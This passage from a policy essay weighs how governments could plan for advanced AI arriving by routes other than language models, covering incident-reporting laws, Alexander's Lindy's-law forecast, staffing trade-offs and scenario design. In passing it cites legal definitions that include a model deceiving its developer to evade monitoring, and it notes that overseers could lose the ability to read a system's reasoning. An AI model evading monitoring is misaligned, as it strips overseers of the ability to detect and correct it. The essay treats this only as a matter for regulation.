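Incident reporting would also work for any of the six routes, because the definitions concern harm and have little to do with how a system works. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California requires a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, and both require a developer to warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

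The weakness is that the duty to report covers only developers above the threshold. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. Its protections for employees who report dangers also cover only the staff of frontier developers, though older whistleblower laws still apply elsewhere. Legislators could fix the reporting gap with fairly little added burden by requiring reports of serious harm regardless of the amount of computation, since a small company that never had an incident would have nothing to file.

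Emergency plans need the least change. A hospital that can work for a week without its computer network can do so whichever kind of AI shuts the network down. Plans for mass unemployment or a flood of fake evidence in court also depend mainly on what AI can do and how cheaply. The plans would still have to allow for different timing, since a ministry might get years of warning if advanced AI develops from language models and very little if it comes from a brain-like learner.

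### Alexander's case that the cost is small

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that a paradigm change might hardly affect the forecasts. He estimated how long the next big advance would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

In 2026, transformers and language models were nine years old, and modern deep learning was 16. The median wait is therefore nine years for another advance as important as language models, and 16 years for one as important as deep learning. Alexander also gave a 25% chance that the first would come within three years, and a 25% chance that the second would come within five.

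His 25% figures follow if the present is equally likely to be any point in a paradigm's life. There is then a one-in-four chance that the paradigm is in its last quarter. In that case at least three-quarters of its life has passed, so the time remaining is at most a third of its current age: 9 / 3 = 3 years, and 16 / 3 ≈ 5.3 years. The same calculation works for the other steps he listed:

| Step | Year | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% chance within |
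|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformers and language models | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

The answer depends heavily on how far back researchers would have to go. Alexander says sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the mistake came with language models, which gives the three-year figure. Someone who thinks the field has been wrong since 1967 would estimate 20 years.

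The method estimates when the next advance of a given size will come, but that advance might not be the one that AI needs. Researchers would take longer than estimated if they needed two such advances or tried a wrong one first. Alexander thinks Lindy's law is more likely to overestimate the time needed, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI may soon help them.

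Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the chips. He thinks the leading companies will not risk a new approach while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects they would spend a few months trying ideas researchers had already proposed, and scaling would resume "from wherever it left off". On this view, extending today's trends is the best way to forecast AI even if language models fail.

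Even the people most confident that language models will fail have little reason to feel safe until 2050. A ministry that prepares for advanced AI in the early 2030s because it expects language models to produce it may well be right about the year, even if the AI arrives by another route.

It leaves open how much computation the new machine would need. Alexander assumes that a company would train the machine with about as much computation as it uses for language models, in which case the legal thresholds would work normally. But if the new method needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, a company with a large data centre could run it at many times the necessary scale, and progress might jump far ahead instead of resuming from the old trend.

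He also assumes that a leading AI company would be the one to succeed. That is quite likely, since such a company could copy a promising idea quickly and would have customers and chips. But investors have already funded LeCun and Silver to pursue other approaches while language models are still improving. Their companies might train something above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid the state laws' heaviest duties, because those duties depend on revenue and a new laboratory may have almost none.

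He also doesn't discuss safety methods. If he is entirely right, and a leading company switches to a new paradigm in 2030 after a few months of confusion, regulators would know the company and could see its data centres. But its overseers might have to replace their tests, and could lose the ability to read the system's reasoning, just as the company resumed scaling. After years of studying language models, safety researchers would have had perhaps months to study the replacement.

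Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years therefore makes it more important to plan for other routes. A 20-year delay would give everybody time to start again, as GO-Science's slow scenario roughly assumes, but three to five years would leave very little time. Governments routinely prepare for events with much less than a 25% chance of happening.

### The price of variety

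Covering more routes has costs too. Suppose a ministry has ten people to prepare for advanced AI. It gives language models an 81% chance of coming first and everything else 19%, as in the earlier Bayes example. Suppose also that results grow with the square root of the staff, so four times as many people get twice as much done. The value of a division of staff is then 0.81 × √(people on language models) + 0.19 × √(people on other routes):

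| Staff on language models | Staff on other routes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 |

Assigning one person to other routes is better than assigning none, but assigning two is no better than none. Splitting the team evenly would be a serious mistake. The best division is only about 2% better than the worst sensible one, so by this calculation a single-route plan is not a disaster.

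The calculation leaves out other people's work. Thousands of people already study how to make language models safe, so the ministry's tenth person would add little there. Hardly anyone is working out what a regulator should do about a brain-like learner, and one person might produce the first usable plan. But that person would be planning for a machine nobody can examine, and much of the work could prove useless. In 2016 Christiano made this argument for studying existing methods, and it is still a good one.

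Broadening legal rules to cover everything also makes them worse. If legislators lowered the threshold to just under 10²⁴ FLOP to catch the lifetime learner, they would also regulate any model trained with at least about three times the computation of GPT-3. Smaller companies would then face duties designed for the largest, an outcome California's act was meant to avoid. After a public consultation, the EU raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP.

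If lawmakers define dangerous AI by what it can do, developers often won't know whether a system qualifies until after training. California's Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does quite well on the first two criteria, while a description such as "any system able to do most human work" does badly on all three.

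Officials also act more readily on specific advice. A minister can tell a regulator to inspect training runs above a certain size, but it is much harder to act on a list of seven ways AI might arrive, each with its own warning signs. MTAIR's map of routes was hard to act on for this reason.

### Keeping other routes in the set

One way for planners to include other routes without giving them equal attention is to make the route an axis of the scenario set. A single axis can't represent all six routes, but it could represent the difference that matters most for the planners' measures, which is probably whether advanced AI is expensive or cheap to build. The ministry in the first section could combine this axis with one for the pace of progress. In the scenario where progress is sudden and AI is cheap to build, an unknown laboratory would overtake the big companies, and the ministry's inspectors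 would have missed it because they were visiting other sites.

However, a two-axis set has room for only one other uncertainty, so the ministry would lose its axis for the number of developers, though a cheap method would probably spread to many of them anyway. The set would also hide some differences between routes. A brain emulation and a huge game-playing network might both be expensive, but only the emulation could claim legal rights. Reviewers who reasoned as GO-Science's team did about access might also reject the cheap future as inconsistent.

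A reserved wild card takes less work. The ministry could write its usual four scenarios about language models and spend one day a year on a route it considers unlikely. It might consider the lifetime learner one year and an emulation the next, and ask which of its existing plans would fail. An afternoon would be enough to find most of the problems described in this section. But people can enjoy such an exercise and change nothing afterwards. Wild cards are also easy to cut when somebody adapts the set for another purpose, as the health department did with GO-Science's two slower scenarios.

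Writers could also state probabilities. *AI 2027* would have been more useful to governments if its forecasts had separated slow scaling from failed scaling. A scenario set could begin with the probability its writers assign to the first advanced AI coming from something other than language models, ideally by decade, since most of that probability may fall after 2035. Readers would then know that a route had been left out because the writers thought it unlikely, and could disagree.

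Most of these numbers would be guesses, which is why Cotra left a similar calculation out of Bio Anchors. A guess published by a respected group could also start a cascade in which others repeat it. The group could reduce this risk by giving a range and saying whose judgment it was.

Planners could instead agree in advance on observations that would make them rewrite the set:

- Language models stop improving for a year although developers keep using more computation.
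- A system trained without human text begins to hold a conversation.
- A new kind of learner matches language models at ordinary computer work with a hundredth of the training compute.
- Outside researchers confirm that an emulated mouse behaves like the original.

Alexander's argument predicts the first sign, which METR's measurements or something like them would show. The last sign would probably give decades of notice. The second and third would be the most urgent. If Byrnes is right, they might appear only months before superintelligence, or inside a company that told nobody.

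Somebody would also have to be responsible for looking. California's Department of Technology could do this as part of its yearly review of the law's definitions, which is first due by 1 January 2027. New York's new office has to recommend any updates to the state's law each year from 2028. Both reviews would need to consider models trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP, and legislators would then have to pass the changes. That could easily take longer than the whole transition, for which Byrnes allows two years at most.
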